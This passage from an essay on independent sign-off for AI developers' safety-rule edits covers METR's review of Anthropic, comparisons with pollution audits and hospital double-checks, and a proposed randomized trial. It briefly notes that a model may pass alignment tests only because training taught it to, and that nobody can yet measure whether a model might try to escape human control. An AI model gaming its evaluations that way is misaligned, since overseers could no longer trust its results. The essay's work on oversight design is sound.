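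In October 2026 Anthropic offered better terms. It promised a METR team access similar to an employee's and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still insist on some redactions.

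Three weeks later, METR published two documents based on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

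One detail that did become public shows how wording can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Few readers of the public sentence would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

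Access doesn't solve the measurement problem. In Gujarat, a second engineer could check a reading by visiting the same chimney with the same equipment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test simply because its training taught it to do well on such tests. METR found that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Reviewers in this position are giving an expert opinion, and a second honest expert could disagree.

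### Four conditions

The table compares the reviews on four conditions that might separate a real check from a ritual.

| Review | Refusal binds? | Reviewer sees the evidence directly? | Pay independent of the people reviewed? | Random re-checks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system (Duflo and colleagues) | No, the regulator decides | Could, but often didn't | No | No | 29% of readings falsely compliant |
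| Gujarat, new system (Duflo and colleagues) | No, the regulator decides | Yes | Yes | Yes, 20% | False compliance down about 80% |
| Bank risk officers (Ellul and Yerramilli) | Varies | Yes, as insiders | No | Not measured | More powerful officers, less risk |
| Compulsory double-checks (Westbrook and colleagues) | Usually | Rarely without a hint | Same employer | No | No clear effect on errors |
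| Outside approval of software (DORA) | Yes | Often only a description | Usually the same employer | Rarely | Slower, no fewer failures |

With so few cases, anyone who looks for conditions after seeing the results will find some that fit. Still, direct access to the evidence seems to matter most. The second nurse and the software committee can both refuse to sign off, but they mostly rely on what the first nurse or the programmer tells them. So a reviewer of policy edits should be able to rerun the tests or read a sample of the conversations, and should form a view before reading the argument for the change.

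The Gujarat auditors couldn't issue a binding refusal, which suggests that reviewers may not need that power when a regulator can enforce the rules. The regulator behind those auditors could cut off a factory's electricity. METR has no comparable authority behind it when it says that a model may have crossed a threshold. Without such a regulator, the company could proceed despite a reviewer's objection unless the reviewer's own refusal was binding.

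A reviewer who wants a developer to hire them again has a reason to be lenient. High rank may partly offset this incentive, though the evidence, which comes from bank risk officers, is only correlational. AI developers could instead pay into a common fund that chooses the reviewers, so that no company could reward a lenient reviewer with more work.

The five tests of independence cover who the reviewers are and what power they have, but they don't include random re-checks. Re-checks are useful because even an independent reviewer can get lazy, and because they cover what happens after approval. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. More care in approving the written rule would not have exposed the gap, but testing a few random cases every week might have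 done so much sooner.

### What review costs

Reviewers also stop useful edits. Suppose a company proposes 100 edits in a year, of which 20 are harmful and 80 are useful. If its reviewers stop 70% of the harmful edits and mistakenly refuse 10% of the useful ones, they stop 14 harmful edits and eight useful ones. Leaving delay aside, the review is worthwhile if a harmful edit does at least 57% (8/14) as much damage as a useful edit does good. If only five of the 100 edits are harmful, the reviewers stop 3.5 harmful edits on average and 9.5 useful ones. For the review to be worthwhile, a harmful edit then has to do at least 2.7 times as much damage as a useful one does good.

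On these figures, outside approval is best limited to edits that weaken protection against serious harm, because those edits are more likely to be harmful and do more damage when they are. Sending every change of tone to an outside panel would mostly block improvements. These losses are easy to overlook, because people who would have benefited from a refused edit usually never learn of it.

A two-week delay matters little for a safety framework that a company revises once a year, but a lot for a chatbot that changes every few days. In the Australian hospital, each double-check averaged 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The DORA researchers warn that slow approval can also make teams save up changes and submit them together. That would be especially bad for safety rules, because reviewers could more easily miss a small loosening among 80 other changes.

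Independent sign-off can also leave nobody feeling responsible. A product manager may take less care over an edit because a reviewer will look at it, while the reviewer assumes that the product manager has already checked it. The FAA's trust in the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on its behalf had a similar effect. A company can reduce this risk by having one named reviewer write down the reasons for each approval and someone else re-examine a random sample later.

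These costs need not be prohibitive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call the figures far from definitive, partly because the cost estimate leaves out some of what the plants spent on reducing pollution. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an AI developer.

### A trial an AI developer could run

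An AI developer could test independent sign-off much as Duflo and colleagues tested independent audits. For a year or two, it would send a random half of the proposed edits that loosen a safety rule to independent reviewers and the other half through the usual review. Urgent repairs and edits that make a rule stricter would go ahead as normal.

The independent reviewers would be chosen at random from a pool of qualified people whom the company doesn't pay directly. They would see the raw test results and could refuse an edit. Other experts would re-examine one decision in five. At the end, an outside panel would judge whether each edit in the trial had good evidence that the lower protection was enough, without knowing who had reviewed it. The main result would be the share of proposed edits that took effect without such evidence. The company would also record how long each review took and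 how many well-supported edits the reviewers refused, because those are the drawbacks of independent review.

The trial needn't be very large. Suppose 40% of the edits under the usual review take effect without good evidence, and the company wants to detect a fall to 20%. The two rates average 30%, so the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, each group needs about 16 × 0.21 / 0.2² = 84 edits. The loosened commitments that Zhu counted would be more than enough, but they came from seven companies over several years. A single developer would probably have to include its internal content standards and annotator instructions, which it can change much more often.

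Measuring harm directly would take more work, because the effect of one edit is too small to detect. The company could write two versions of its rules, one with the edits approved by the usual review and one with those approved by the independent reviewers, and train a small model on each. Suppose a model trained on the starting rules gives a bad answer in 9% of difficult test conversations. If one version included 18 edits that loosened the rules, each raising that rate by a relative 2%, and the other included nine, the models would give bad answers about 12.9% and 10.8% of the time. Around 3,700 test conversations per model would be enough to detect the difference.

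Staff could keep a loosening out of the trial by describing it as a clarification, so someone outside the product team should classify each edit before anyone knows which review it will get. Staff might also withdraw an edit that was assigned to independent review and resubmit it, hoping it is assigned to the other group. The company could prevent this by keeping resubmitted edits in their original group. People who know an outsider may read their proposal will also probably prepare better evidence for all their edits. That would benefit users, but it would make the two groups look more alike and hide some of the effect of independent review.

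A third group of about 84 edits could also help the trial answer a question that Duflo and colleagues had to leave open. The same independent reviewers would examine these edits with the same access, but could only give advice. If the company loosened its rules just as carefully in this group as in the one where reviewers could refuse, then independence and access would account for most of the benefit, and developers could avoid the delays and deadlocks that a veto can cause. If the advice made little difference, the power to refuse would be the part most worth securing.

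A company that expected an embarrassing result would have little reason to take part unless a regulator required it or customers asked for it. If it did take part, it would be tempted to publish only good news. It should therefore make the plan public before assigning the first edit, and give the outside panel the right to publish the results without the company's consent.
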